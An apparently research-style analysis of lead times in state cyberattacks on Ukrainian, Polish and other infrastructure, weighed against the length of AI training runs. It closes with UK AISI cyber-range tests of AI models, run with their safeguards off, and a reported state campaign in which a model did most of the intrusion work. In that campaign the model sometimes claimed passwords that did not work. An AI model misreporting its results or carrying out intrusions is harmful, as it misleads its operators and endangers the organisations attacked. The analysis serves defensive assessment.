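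Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, accepts the point about other hacking but not the one about bombers. A bomb's explosive power does not depend on the target, and the crew still control the bomb if the enemy sees them coming. Hackers can lose their whole capability as soon as the victim notices them. This seems right, and it explains why reconnaissance takes up so much of a cyber operation. Hackers with poor intelligence about their target may have no capability at all.

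Healey also wants to add secrecy as a fourth variable. He says the makers of Stuxnet worked slowly to stay hidden, whereas the Chinese hackers known as Hafnium, who broke into more than 30,000 email servers, barely tried to hide and so could move faster. Maschmeyer answers that secrecy is a minimum requirement, because an operation fails if the victim discovers it before it takes effect. He adds that Hafnium started small and expanded only after a security company detected it, and that it was spying rather than disrupting.

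Maschmeyer is right that some secrecy is essential, but attackers can choose how long they need it. An attacker who plans to spend a year inside a network has to be far more careful than one who plans to strike within days. Healey's version is therefore more useful for estimating lead times. A state that expects to use its access only once, and does not mind being identified afterwards, can skip some of the slow work.

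Their most important disagreement is about attacks that reach many victims at once, which Healey calls "one-to-multitude". He thinks researchers underrate these attacks because they study one attacker and one victim at a time. He counts NotPetya among them, and is not surprised that it was one of the most successful operations Maschmeyer found. Maschmeyer replies that attackers are more likely to lose control of larger attacks, and that an attack with unpredictable effects rarely serves a particular goal.

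NotPetya supports Maschmeyer's reply, but one of Healey's other examples shows its limits. Russian intelligence broke into the software company SolarWinds and gained access to 18,000 organisations, of which it exploited little more than a hundred. Maschmeyer regards espionage as outside his theory, so he would not count this as a test. But the SolarWinds operation, like the one through M.E.Doc, used a supplier to reach many organisations, and the attackers were selective about what they did next. So NotPetya was probably imprecise more because its worm spread by itself than because it came through a supplier. A saboteur could use a supplier to get into one company quickly and then work there by hand, although the work inside would take longer.

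Healey's remaining objections are about evidence that did not exist when Maschmeyer wrote his article. He argues that many small attacks might add up to a large effect, states at war might take greater risks, and new technology might favour attackers. Maschmeyer thinks technology could change how much each trade-off matters but will not remove any of them. He also expects hacking to become less attractive as a goal becomes more urgent, and a government trying to stop a training run before it finishes would have a very urgent goal.

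### Stockpiling access and tools

The most practical objection is that states do not have to start from nothing. The security specialist Dave Aitel makes it in his notes on a 2022 paper by Maschmeyer and Myriam Dunn Cavelty about the war in Ukraine. He says that any competent organisation works on escaping the trilemma. It finds or buys software flaws that nobody else knows about, to get in quickly and quietly, and keeps tested tools ready, to make their effects predictable. He calls this "arsenal management" and gives the example of PIPEDREAM, a ready-made toolkit for attacking industrial systems.

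Aitel is right that a state can do much of the work before it decides to strike. How much time this saves depends on what the state has stored. An unknown flaw in a common program shortens the break-in at any organisation that uses the program, and ready-made tools shorten the programming and some of the testing. But the attackers still have to learn how each victim has arranged its network and where it keeps its backups, as Sandworm did at Ukrenergo. Maschmeyer (2022), in *Infiltrate, Exploit, Manipulate*, argues that a 2022 attack on Ukraine's grid failed because the hackers adapted their code from 2016 instead of preparing properly.

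Stockpiling also shortens only the order-to-effect time, not the campaign lead time. That limit matters little to a government that knows years ahead what it might want to attack. Stockpiling helps much less if the target is new, as the computers for a frontier training run often are.

Stored capabilities can also be lost, through discovery or through use. PIPEDREAM's discovery gave defenders a chance to prepare for it, which Aitel himself describes as a probable success for the other side's counter-operations. Cisco Talos noted that by releasing NotPetya, the attackers gave up the ability to run any program at 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses. It judged with moderate confidence that they would not have done so unless they had, or could easily get, similar access to their most important targets.

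Aitel adds that successful operations often look like ordinary faults, such as a radar that breaks down or a train delayed by a signalling problem. If so, states with good arsenals may already have escaped the trilemma without anyone noticing, though nobody can count such cases.

The M.E.Doc case shows how easily attackers can lose stored access. The first tampered update, on 14 April 2017, gave the attackers access to a large share of Ukraine's businesses, but ESET found no backdoor in the four updates released from 24 April to 10 May. The attackers put it back on 15 May, then lost most of their access to those businesses two days later, apparently because the company released an update they had not expected. They could restore the backdoor because they still had access to the supplier. A state that relied on stored access to a single target might have no other way in. It would also have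 to keep checking that its access still worked, which would give the victim more chances to notice.

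## Operations of 2022 and 2023, mostly in Ukraine

Russian hackers had been attacking Ukrainian networks for years before Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, and they had a long time to prepare for a date that their own government would choose. Once the invasion stalled, they had to find new victims quickly during the war. The operations of 2022 and 2023 therefore give evidence both on how well access gained in advance works and on how fast a state can act without it.

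In *Russia's War in Ukraine*, a study for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, Black (2023) dates the start of the preparations to March 2021, when Russia was massing troops near the border and its hackers stepped up their efforts to enter important Ukrainian networks and stay there. Russian military intelligence also reportedly revived dormant intrusions from as far back as 2019 and used them on the day of the invasion. Where the hackers relied on those oldest intrusions, the access lead time was more than two years, but they are very unlikely to have spent all that time preparing to erase data.

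### Viasat, a year or an evening

The best-known attack of that first day hit KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat, whose customers included Ukraine's armed forces and police. The hackers entered the management network through a control centre in Turin and ran a wiper called AcidRain on customers' modems, overwriting memory that the modems needed to get online. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), a flood of malicious traffic began at 3:02 a.m. UTC, and from about 4:15 modems across much of Europe dropped off the network in large numbers. Slowik notes in *Reviewing the 2022 KA-SAT Incident & Implications for Distributed Communication Environments* (2024) that the flood began about ten minutes after President Putin announced the invasion.

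Estimates of the preparation time for the Viasat hack differ more widely than in any earlier case. Maschmeyer (2024), in *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War*, writes that AcidRain most likely took over a year of intensive work. In Viasat's account, the hackers started trying to log in at 5 p.m. local time on 23 February, the evening before the attack, and failed several times before they succeeded. Mark Colaluca, the company's chief information security officer, gave this account at a conference in 2023, according to The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* covers the same talk but puts the first attempts at around 6 p.m. and the successful one hours later. If the first attempt was at 5 p.m., the mass loss of modems came about 12 hours later.

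Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. The 12 hours are roughly the time between access to the management network and the disruption. Before that evening, the attackers needed a wiper that worked on the modems, knowledge of how the operators managed them, and a working login. Colaluca said parts of the attack showed a deep understanding of the network. A year of preparation is plausible, but nobody can check it against the published evidence. Maschmeyer does not explain what filled the year, and *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023) finds public reporting too thin to reconstruct how the attackers prepared their tools. They may have saved time by reusing code. Slowik points out that AcidRain resembles part of an older program that Sandworm used against routers, though he does not think the resemblance proves a connection.

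The failed logins are odd, because attackers who had secured access months earlier should not have needed several attempts on the night of the invasion. They may have had a stock of stolen passwords, some of which no longer worked, or they may have been inside before without leaving traces. In 2023, Viasat still did not know how the attackers got in. Colaluca ruled out default passwords and a previously unknown software flaw, and said the company had considered an insider. If none of the logins had worked, Russia would have missed its chosen time, so the attack may have come closer to failing than its timing suggests.

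The flood of traffic was a separate attack, which kept disconnected modems from coming back online. It came from equipment on customers' premises that the hackers must have compromised beforehand. Nobody has published how or when they did this, so the 12 hours cover only the wiper attack. Slowik thinks that at least two teams were involved and that they did not coordinate. He attributes the wiper to Sandworm but leaves open who ran the flood.

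The Viasat attack meets the test of timing as clearly as any case on record, but it did far too much damage outside Ukraine to count as precise. It disabled between 40,000 and 45,000 modems. Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands in the rest of Europe. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with 5,800 wind turbines, though they kept running automatically.

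It is also unclear whether the attack cut off Ukrainian troops, which was presumably its aim. Victor Zhora, by then a senior Ukrainian cyber official, first spoke of a "really huge loss in communications", but later said that the army used Viasat only as a backup. Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, is less willing to dismiss the attack's effect. Commanders who defended Kyiv said that Russian jamming had cut their communications, and he thinks soldiers in battle may not have known whether jamming or hacking was to blame. That is possible, but if so, nobody can say how much the hack contributed.

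### How quickly the stored access ran out

Russia launched many attacks at the start of the war but did not keep up the pace. In the counts Bateman collects, Microsoft found that destructive attacks hit 22 organisations in the first week, about three a week over the next five weeks, and one a week by mid-April. It saw almost none in August and September. The security company Mandiant, which counts attacks rather than victims, found five in the first week and fewer than one a week from then until October. Microsoft also identified four new destructive programs in the first week but none between early April and late June.

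Black thinks the hackers used up their access faster than they could replace it. That would not have mattered if Kyiv had fallen within days, as Russia expected. When it did not, the hackers needed targets they had not prepared for, and Black thinks they had to use new access before they had explored it properly.

Russian operators also lost access they had never used. In January 2022, more than a month before the invasion, Russian military intelligence released a wiper called WhisperGate. Black calls the release a probable miscalculation because it wasted access and alerted defenders around the world. The troops on the border had already given defenders a good reason to look for intruders. American military specialists had been searching Ukrainian networks alongside local staff since December, and they reportedly removed destructive malware already in place at Ukrainian Railways.

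The decline may have causes other than lost access. Black suggests that Russia may have come to value access more for spying as the war went on. Bateman puts more weight on Ukraine's defences and on a shortage of capacity, since Russia kept hacking other countries at the same time. The claim that access ran out is an inference from the pattern of attacks, because nobody outside the Russian services has a list of the networks they could enter. Documented Russian efforts to get back into Ukrainian networks make the inference fairly good, but Russia could have run short of people as well as access.

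The hackers adapted by simplifying their work. They had used at least a dozen destructive programs in the opening campaign, but afterwards relied mainly on one, CaddyWiper. Black thinks such simple tools let less expert staff carry out attacks. The hackers preferred to break in through known flaws in routers, firewalls and email servers. Victims often failed to clean these devices after an attack, so the hackers could sometimes strike the same network again.

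Maschmeyer writes that most of the wipers released at the start of the invasion took at most a few weeks to prepare. Russia had infiltrated some of the victims in 2019 or 2021, so this can't be the time from first access to attack in those cases. It presumably describes the work on the malware and the attack itself. He also notes that none of the more than 20 wipers spread out of control as NotPetya did, and takes this as a sign that the attackers deliberately gave up intensity to keep control. The wartime wipers were quick and weak, as his trilemma predicts, but they were also contained, which it doesn't predict. Microsoft reported that the wipers had only a "limited operational impact" on the victims.

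In early October 2022, Russian hackers used Prestige ransomware to disrupt transport and logistics companies in Ukraine and Poland. Black dates their first access to mid-May, an access lead time of roughly 140 days, so not every wartime attack was rushed. The quiet summer may have been spent partly on preparation. He warns against interpreting such gaps as exhaustion, because hackers have to find new access and replace their tools before another round of attacks.

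The attackers were still looking for old access years later. The Record reports that CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency response team, found attackers returning to organisations they had breached before to check whether the old passwords and weaknesses still worked, which they sometimes did. According to UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, CERT-UA also says that APT28, another group linked to Russian military intelligence, studies an organisation's network and internal procedures for about six months before attacking. That is longer than a 90-day training run, so even experienced hackers in a long war do not always choose the quick method.

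### Ukrtelecom, Kyivstar and the use of insiders

The fastest successful attack on a major Ukrainian company hit Ukrtelecom, the state-owned internet and telephone provider, on 28 March 2022. The company's chief information officer said the hackers had used the login of an employee in territory that Russia had recently occupied. Ukrtelecom's connectivity fell by 85 per cent, according to Bateman, and most of it returned by the next day. DatacenterDynamics puts the outage at about 15 hours, while Maschmeyer says it lasted close to 24.

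Maschmeyer says the attack took only a month to prepare, but he does not give a starting date. If Russian troops took the territory during the invasion, the hackers got in with the employee's login from there no more than 32 days before the attack. Unless they also had older, unreported access, the whole operation would have been at least eight weeks shorter than a 90-day training run.

It is less clear that the attack on Ukrtelecom was precise. It hit a chosen company, and Maschmeyer reports no damage elsewhere. But the hackers' reason for choosing that day is unknown, and they may have intended to do more than they managed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attack on Ukraine Telecoms Provider Caused by Compromised Employee Credentials* reports that they tried to disable the company's equipment and servers, take control of its network, and change employees' passwords. BTW Media relays a statement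 by Ukraine's state cyber agency that security staff detected and countered the hackers' reconnaissance before the main attack.

As at Aramco and Sony, the victim caused some of the disruption itself. Bateman reports that Ukrtelecom restricted service for most private and business customers to keep the armed forces and critical infrastructure connected. Ukraine said that military operations were unaffected. The attack succeeded, with some unintended help from the company, if the hackers wanted to cut off civilians for a day, but it failed if they wanted to cut off the army. The case is strong evidence that a disruptive attack can be fast, but it does not show that such an attack can be precise.

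Maschmeyer argues that the hackers could move this fast only because Russia had captured the area where the employee was. It is unclear how they obtained the login, but he thinks it unlikely that the employee gave it up willingly. More generally, he says that an insider can ease the trade-offs in his trilemma, since bribing or blackmailing someone may be quicker than finding a technical weakness. Mandiant had also seen Russian operators use data centres in occupied territory to get into the corporate network of the gas company Naftogaz.

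An insider mainly shortens the break-in. The hackers at Ukrtelecom still had to explore the network, and the company's staff noticed them. A state with no troops near the target can also take a long time to find an insider. Dutch intelligence reportedly recruited the engineer linked to Stuxnet two years before he visited Natanz. Stealing an employee's password by email is much easier, but hackers did that in most of the earlier cases and still took weeks or months.

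On 12 December 2023, malware that Maschmeyer attributes to Sandworm wrecked the core of the network at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. Nearly 24 million customers lost mobile signal and internet access, and the outage lasted for days. Maschmeyer quotes Illia Vitiuk of Ukraine's security service as saying the hackers got in "through a company insider". Court (2023) reports in *Kyivstar CEO* that chief executive Oleksandr Komarov blamed an employee's compromised account. An employee whose account is compromised has not necessarily helped the hackers, so the two statements may describe the same event or different ones.

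Whichever is right, the account does not seem to have made the operation fast. The Record's *CEO of Ukraine's largest telecom operator describes Russian cyberattack* says the hackers had probably been inside for months, which is too vague to compare with either reference training run. The hackers may have used the extra time to do more damage, since Kyivstar's customers were offline for days and Ukrtelecom's for less than a day.

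The attack on Kyivstar hit its target and did lasting harm. It also interfered with air raid alerts, though it is unclear whether the hackers intended this. There is no public explanation for the date, so they may have struck when they were ready. The case is therefore better evidence of how much damage a patient intruder can do than of how much time preparing such an attack requires.

### Industroyer2, stopped in April 2022

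Attackers can also save time by reusing malware. On 8 April 2022, Sandworm tried to cut off electricity in a Ukrainian region with Industroyer2, a new version of the program it had used near Kyiv in 2016. Zhora said the hackers had planned to leave 1.5 to 2 million people without power. CERT-UA and the security company ESET stopped the attack while it was under way. A document that circulated early on said the hackers had briefly switched off nine substations, but Zhora later called this a mistake and said nobody had lost power.

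Bateman dates the intrusion to "February or possibly earlier", and *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) also reports that preparation began in February. If Sandworm gained access that month, it had between 39 and 66 days before the planned outage. That would be very quick compared with the earlier grid attacks, but the attempt caused no disruption, so there is no lead time to measure.

The hackers had a tested design and years of experience with the Ukrainian grid, but they failed to turn off the power. Black credits Ukraine's better monitoring of its industrial systems after the outages of 2015 and 2016, while Maschmeyer blames the reuse of old code without proper preparation. Both could be right, because hurried attackers have less room for error on a well-monitored network. The new version of the code was also simpler than the original, which had included its own wiper.

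### The substation attack of October 2022

Six months later Sandworm tried a different approach, with more success. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) describes what Mandiant found when it investigated the attack on a Ukrainian energy organisation, which the report does not name. The report is the main source for the claim that Russia can now prepare an attack on a power grid in two months.

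The hackers were in the organisation's network by June 2022, when they installed a tool on an internet-facing server. Proska and colleagues could not establish how the hackers first got in. About a month later, the hackers installed a second tool to keep a hidden connection to the network. They also reached the machine that hosted the control software for the organisation's substations, and may have had access to that software for up to three months.

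On 10 October the hackers ran a program that came with the control software and used it to send commands, probably to open circuit breakers. An unplanned power outage followed. The same day, Russia launched a wave of missile strikes on Ukrainian infrastructure, including in the victim's city. On 12 October the hackers released a new version of CaddyWiper on the victim's office computers.

The wiper did not affect the control system, although the hackers had deleted other evidence there and could have used the wiper to destroy more. Proska and colleagues suggest that different people or teams may have carried out the two attacks without coordinating properly. As at Viasat, several teams working in parallel may have finished the operation sooner, but with less control over it.

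As in 2015, the hackers used the victim's own controls, so they did not have to write software to command the breakers. They mainly had to learn the control software's command language. The organisation was also using an obsolete version of the software that accepted such commands by default. Versions since 2014 had left that feature switched off, so the hackers would have needed another way to issue the commands on an updated system.

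Proska and colleagues write that the hackers may have developed the industrial part of the attack "in as little as two months". They count from the hackers' likely entry into the control system to 23 September, the date on a short script used to launch the attack. Other starting and finishing points give quite different results, and many people have wrongly repeated the figure as the length of the whole operation.

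| Clock runs from | Clock runs to | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First trace in the network, June 2022 | Outage, 10 October | 102 to 131 days |
| First trace in the network, June 2022 | Date on the script, 23 September | 85 to 114 days |
| Possible entry into the control system | Outage, 10 October | Up to three months |
| Possible entry into the control system | Date on the script, 23 September | About two months |
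| Date on the script, 23 September | Outage, 10 October | 17 days |

The first two rows show ranges because Proska and colleagues do not give the day in June. The access lead time was at least 102 days, too long to fit into a 90-day training run. It would fit easily into a 260-day run, unless the hackers had entered the network several months before their first known trace.

Proska and colleagues think the hackers could have finished their preparations by 23 September and then waited for a particular moment to attack, such as the missile strikes. In that case, the preparation took between 85 and 114 days from the first trace of them. It took 90 days or less only if that trace dates from 25 June or later and the hackers had not been inside before then.

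Even that calculation relies heavily on one small script, whose only known function was to start another file. Investigators never recovered that second file, which probably contained the commands for the breakers. The hackers might have written those commands in August or changed them on the morning of the attack, so 23 September is only a reasonable guess at when they were ready.

### The dispute over the two months

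Proska and colleagues think the attack is a sign that Russia has found a faster and repeatable method, and that Sandworm could quickly develop similar attacks on control systems from other manufacturers. Black, who co-wrote Mandiant's report, went further and spoke of a "new era" in cyber conflict, according to Maschmeyer.

Maschmeyer replies that the two months depended on what Sandworm had learned from its earlier grid attacks. He says the second of these also involved the make of control software that the hackers used in 2022. He considers it extremely unlikely that they would have succeeded without this experience. He adds that in 2015 the hackers had already turned off the power with the victim's own controls. It is hard to tell how much technical knowledge carried over from 2016, because the malware used that year, Industroyer, sent its commands directly to the substation equipment.

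Maschmeyer's argument is good for estimating how long a newcomer would need, but weaker for judging what Russia can do, because Sandworm still has the experience and doesn't have to acquire it again for each attack. He accepts that two months would be a significant improvement and that hackers get faster as they learn, though he maintains that they still face the same trade-offs at any given level of skill. That may be true, but a defender will be more concerned about how quickly the attackers are improving.

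Neither side measures all the attacks in the same way. Counting from first access, the attacks of 2015 and 2016 probably took about eight or nine months each. If the hackers got in around June 2022, that year's attack took 102 to 131 days, or about half as long. That supports Mandiant's view that they had become faster, though the improvement is smaller than comparing two months with Maschmeyer's figures of 19 and 31 months suggests.

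The control lead time, by contrast, may have been longer in 2022. In 2016 the hackers were active in the control network for only 16 days before the outage, whereas in 2022 they may have had access to the control system for three months. They brought Industroyer to the 2016 attack, but in 2022 they seem to have worked out the attack after they reached the victim's system. Using the victim's software meant they didn't have to build malware in advance, but they probably had to spend longer in the system, where they could have been caught.

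Maschmeyer also suggests that an insider may have helped, as at Ukrtelecom. After other security specialists commented on his article, he revised it to stress that this was speculation. A simpler explanation is that Sandworm got in through a weak server that faced the internet. Proska and colleagues say that the group often gets in by scanning for such servers, and the first trace in June was on a server of that kind.

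His most damaging objection is that the attack may not have caused a measurable outage. Zhora, who was involved in the investigation, told him it was unclear whether the hackers or the missiles had cut the power, because the strikes had unbalanced the entire grid. Mandiant partly agrees. Nathan Brubaker, who co-wrote its report, said in The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* that his team could not separate the events well enough to say how long the hackers' outage lasted. He still attributes an outage to them, and the article puts it before the widespread strikes. If that order is right, the attack probably worked, but neither Mandiant nor Zhora has published the times needed to confirm it.

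The missiles make it equally hard to judge whether the attack was precise. The hackers reached their target control system, and there are no reports of damage to other organisations. The timing looks deliberate, although Proska and colleagues say they lack the evidence to link the attack to the strikes. The intended effect is unproven, because nobody knows how many people lost power or for how long. Bateman finds that missiles and shells did far more damage to Ukraine's infrastructure than hacking did, so even a successful attack on a few substations would have added little to the damage that day. The attack is good evidence that an experienced team can get from a first known foothold to a working attack on a grid in about four months. It is not yet evidence that anyone has done so precisely, and it took at least 12 days too long to show that anyone could do it within a 90-day run.

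## Recent attacks and the effect of AI on intrusion speed, 2024–2026

The substation attack of October 2022 took at least 102 days from the first trace of the hackers to the outage. Fairly detailed timelines also exist for two later operations, against heating in the Ukrainian city of Lviv and against energy sites in Poland. At one of the Polish sites, the attackers stopped a turbine 11 days after they entered the plant's network. Since then, AI models have become able to do in hours much of the work of breaking into a network, at least in simulations, so the older lead times may be a poor guide to how quickly a state could prepare an attack now.

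### Heating in Lviv, January 2024

Late on 22 January 2024, hackers disrupted heating in a large part of Lviv in sub-zero weather. Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024) reconstruct the attack for Dragos in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, using details that Ukraine's security service shared. They conclude that the hackers used FrostyGoop, malware that sends commands to industrial controllers.

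The hackers may have got in on 17 April 2023 through an internet-facing router. By 26 April they had installed tools that let them return to the network. The next dated steps came on 30 November and 14 December, when they copied stored login details. On 22 January 2024 they connected the network to internet addresses in Moscow, and the heating failed that night.

If the April date is right, the access lead time was 280 days, 20 days longer than the long reference run. But the published timeline has no events in the 218 days between 26 April and 30 November. The hackers may have waited for winter, because an attack on heating does little harm in summer. They may also have spent those months studying the system without leaving traces. Counting from 30 November gives 53 days, which could be closer to the time they needed once they began in earnest, but that is a guess.

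FrostyGoop was technically simpler than Stuxnet. It uses a communication standard from 1979 that controllers across industry still use, and its programmers used a public code library. The company had not properly separated its heating controllers from the rest of its network, so the hackers could send commands directly to the controllers. The hackers made the controllers report false measurements, which caused the heating system to run incorrectly, but they did not try to destroy the equipment.

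The attackers may also have tested the malware on other people's equipment. Graham and colleagues found a settings file with "test" in its name that contained the address of an internet-exposed heating controller of the same make as those in Lviv. They have moderate confidence that someone had used FrostyGoop on such controllers before the Lviv attack. Hackers whose target uses common equipment can practise on other people's devices instead of building replicas, as the saboteurs of Natanz had to do.

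Accounts of the damage differ. According to Graham and colleagues, the company supplied more than 600 apartment buildings and took almost two days to fix the damage. Ukraine's security service told The Record that "more than 600 households" had lost heating and hot water and that the company quickly dealt with the consequences. Local media reported the disruption affected a district of about 100,000 people, which fits 600 buildings much better than 600 households.

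The attack does well on the tests of precision because it hit one company in freezing weather, there are no reports of damage elsewhere, and the loss of heating was very probably intended. The Moscow addresses point towards Russia but don't prove that the Russian government was responsible.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

Almost two years later, on 29 December 2025, attackers struck Polish energy sites during a cold spell with snowstorms. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, describes attacks that day on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. On 8 August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* added a smaller heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents to the list of victims. The full *Follow-Up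 Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs how the attackers reached the smaller plant.

CERT Polska blames a group linked to the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. The Hacker News (2026) notes that ESET and Dragos attributed the activity to a different group, with moderate confidence. The dispute affects any estimate of the campaign's lead time, because the two groups would have brought different experience, but it does not change the dates of the intrusions.

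| Target | Earliest dated activity | Days before the attack | Result on 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large heat and power plant | March 2025 | 273 to 303 | Security software stopped the wiper |
| Wind and solar farms | 8 December | 21 | Grid operators lost remote control, but generation continued |
| Smaller heat and power plant | 18 December | 11 | A turbine stopped, but customers kept heat and electricity |

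The 21 days for the wind and solar farms are a minimum. On 29 December the attackers reset the firewalls through which they had entered, which erased most of the logs, so the true date of entry may never be known. They had also done some of the preparation elsewhere. The faulty software they loaded onto many of the farms' controllers carried a version number that none of the farms used, and CERT Polska infers that they had obtained the original software from outside the farms.

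The attackers could hit so many farms at once because what worked at one farm would often work at the next. The farms used the same few makes of equipment, much of it still with the manufacturer's default passwords, and CERT Polska says that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites. The attackers had enough access to put electricity generation at risk, but they chose instead to wreck the equipment that grid operators use to monitor and control the farms. This took much less knowledge than running the substations would have.

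Intruders were exploring the large plant's network by March 2025, focusing on industrial controls, and in the second half of July they copied the database that held the organisation's login credentials. The activity then paused until late in the year. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people came back, though it thinks the pattern suggests they did. When the attackers released a wiper, the plant's security software detected it altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines. The attackers tried a modified version the same day, which also failed.

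### Eleven days to stop a turbine

The attackers entered the smaller plant through a wind farm. Both sites had equipment on a private mobile network that a grid operator used for communication, and a configuration error let any device on that network contact any other. On 18 December the attackers began searching the network. They found a controller at the plant that still had its default password, and went through it into the plant's industrial network. According to CERT Polska, nobody had seen attackers use this kind of route before.

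The attackers explored the plant between 18 and 25 December. They resumed work at about 5:30 a.m. on 29 December, and by about 7 a.m. they had shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. The attack took 11 days from entry to disruption, far less than any of the Ukrainian grid attacks.

The attack may have taken longer than 11 days to prepare. The attackers could only get into the plant through the wind farm, which they had entered earlier, on an unknown date. In one part of the plant's network, their search also started at the address of the main control system, which made CERT Polska suspect earlier reconnaissance.

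Even if the true figure were several times larger, the attack would fit within a 90-day training run. It was well timed, since the turbine stopped on the same morning as the attacks elsewhere, but its precision in other respects is more doubtful. The attackers seem to have found the plant by searching for whatever they could reach, which is much easier than getting into a plant chosen in advance. They also failed to connect to some of the motor drives, most likely because their reconnaissance was incomplete. If they meant to leave 50,000 people without heat, they failed. The operators began recovery at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, and restored the controllers from backups.

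Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant on the day of the attack, so the plant's managers assumed the contractors' engineers had made a mistake and told CERT Polska only to keep it informed. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks. An isolated attack of the same kind might well have been recorded as an accident.

The attackers spent nine or ten months on the large plant and failed, but stopped a turbine at the smaller one in less than two weeks. This also fits poorly with the view that longer preparation makes an attack more likely to succeed. Three targets are far too few to show a trend, and the large plant had better defences, but the target's security seems to have mattered more here than the length of the preparation.

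### What Volt Typhoon's years of access mean

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the American government links to China, has maintained hidden access for the longest known periods. In February 2024 American agencies reported that it had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included energy, water, transport and communications organisations, and the agencies judged that the group wanted to be able to disrupt them in a crisis or a war.

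Those five years are how long the hackers had access, though people sometimes cite them as a sign of how long such an attack takes to prepare. The agencies described intrusions but no disruption, so the time from first access to disruption can't be measured, and the hackers may have been ready for most of that period. The five years may reflect how slowly the victims noticed as much as how hard the work was.

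A state in this position might need very little time to cause disruption once it gives the order. At the smaller Polish plant, the shutdown came about 90 minutes after the attackers' first activity on the last morning. The decision to strike must have come earlier, but investigators can only date what happens on the victim's computers.

Such a state would not always be able to strike within hours, though. Attackers who can read an electricity company's email can't necessarily switch off its power, and if they have never tried to reach the control system, they may find that they can't. Old access can also fail when it is needed. Whoever stole the large Polish plant's credentials in July had good reason to think that they could wipe its computers, but the security software stopped the December attack.

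### AI models in simulated networks

The best evidence on how AI changes these timelines comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI builds simulated company networks (cyber ranges) and tells a model to attack them without human help.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results on a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial systems, in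 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the office part of Cooling Tower, before it reached any industrial equipment.

These networks were much easier to attack than most real ones. They were small and had no defenders or defensive software, and the model started with access to them. It was also not penalized for setting off alarms. Disruption was not the goal either. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the final objective of The Last Ones as stealing data from a protected database.

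AISI then built a harder range, called Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December 2026. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps its research systems separate from its corporate ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the network had stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier range, no way in deliberately planted by its designers. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

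| Range | Model | Reported | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed |
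| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median times to crack the range of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which cost $168 per run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, presumably in its fastest run.

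The models did not disrupt anything, but an attacker who got as far as they did in Zero Energy would have finished most of the work of a data-wiping attack. At the large Polish plant, the attackers used the same kind of administrative control that the models gained to send their wiper to the other computers on the network.

But Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no passwords. Help Net Security lists other limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one of the usual Windows protections was also off. The range had automatic security software but nobody watching for intruders. It was also unusually tidy, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the old equipment that builds up in a real company. Some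 of these differences made the test easier than a real attack, but others may have made it harder, because old equipment and careless users help attackers.

AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a bigger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could all improve on it. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. These positions are compatible, because the test gives strong evidence that models can find their way through an unfamiliar network quickly but almost none about whether they can do it unnoticed.

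### AI in real intrusions

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The model sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so people had to check its results. The campaign was espionage, so it can't show how long an attack takes to reach disruption, but sabotage would have required much the same early steps. In July 2026, AI agents being tested also broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but the break-in was neither a state operation nor a disruptive attack.

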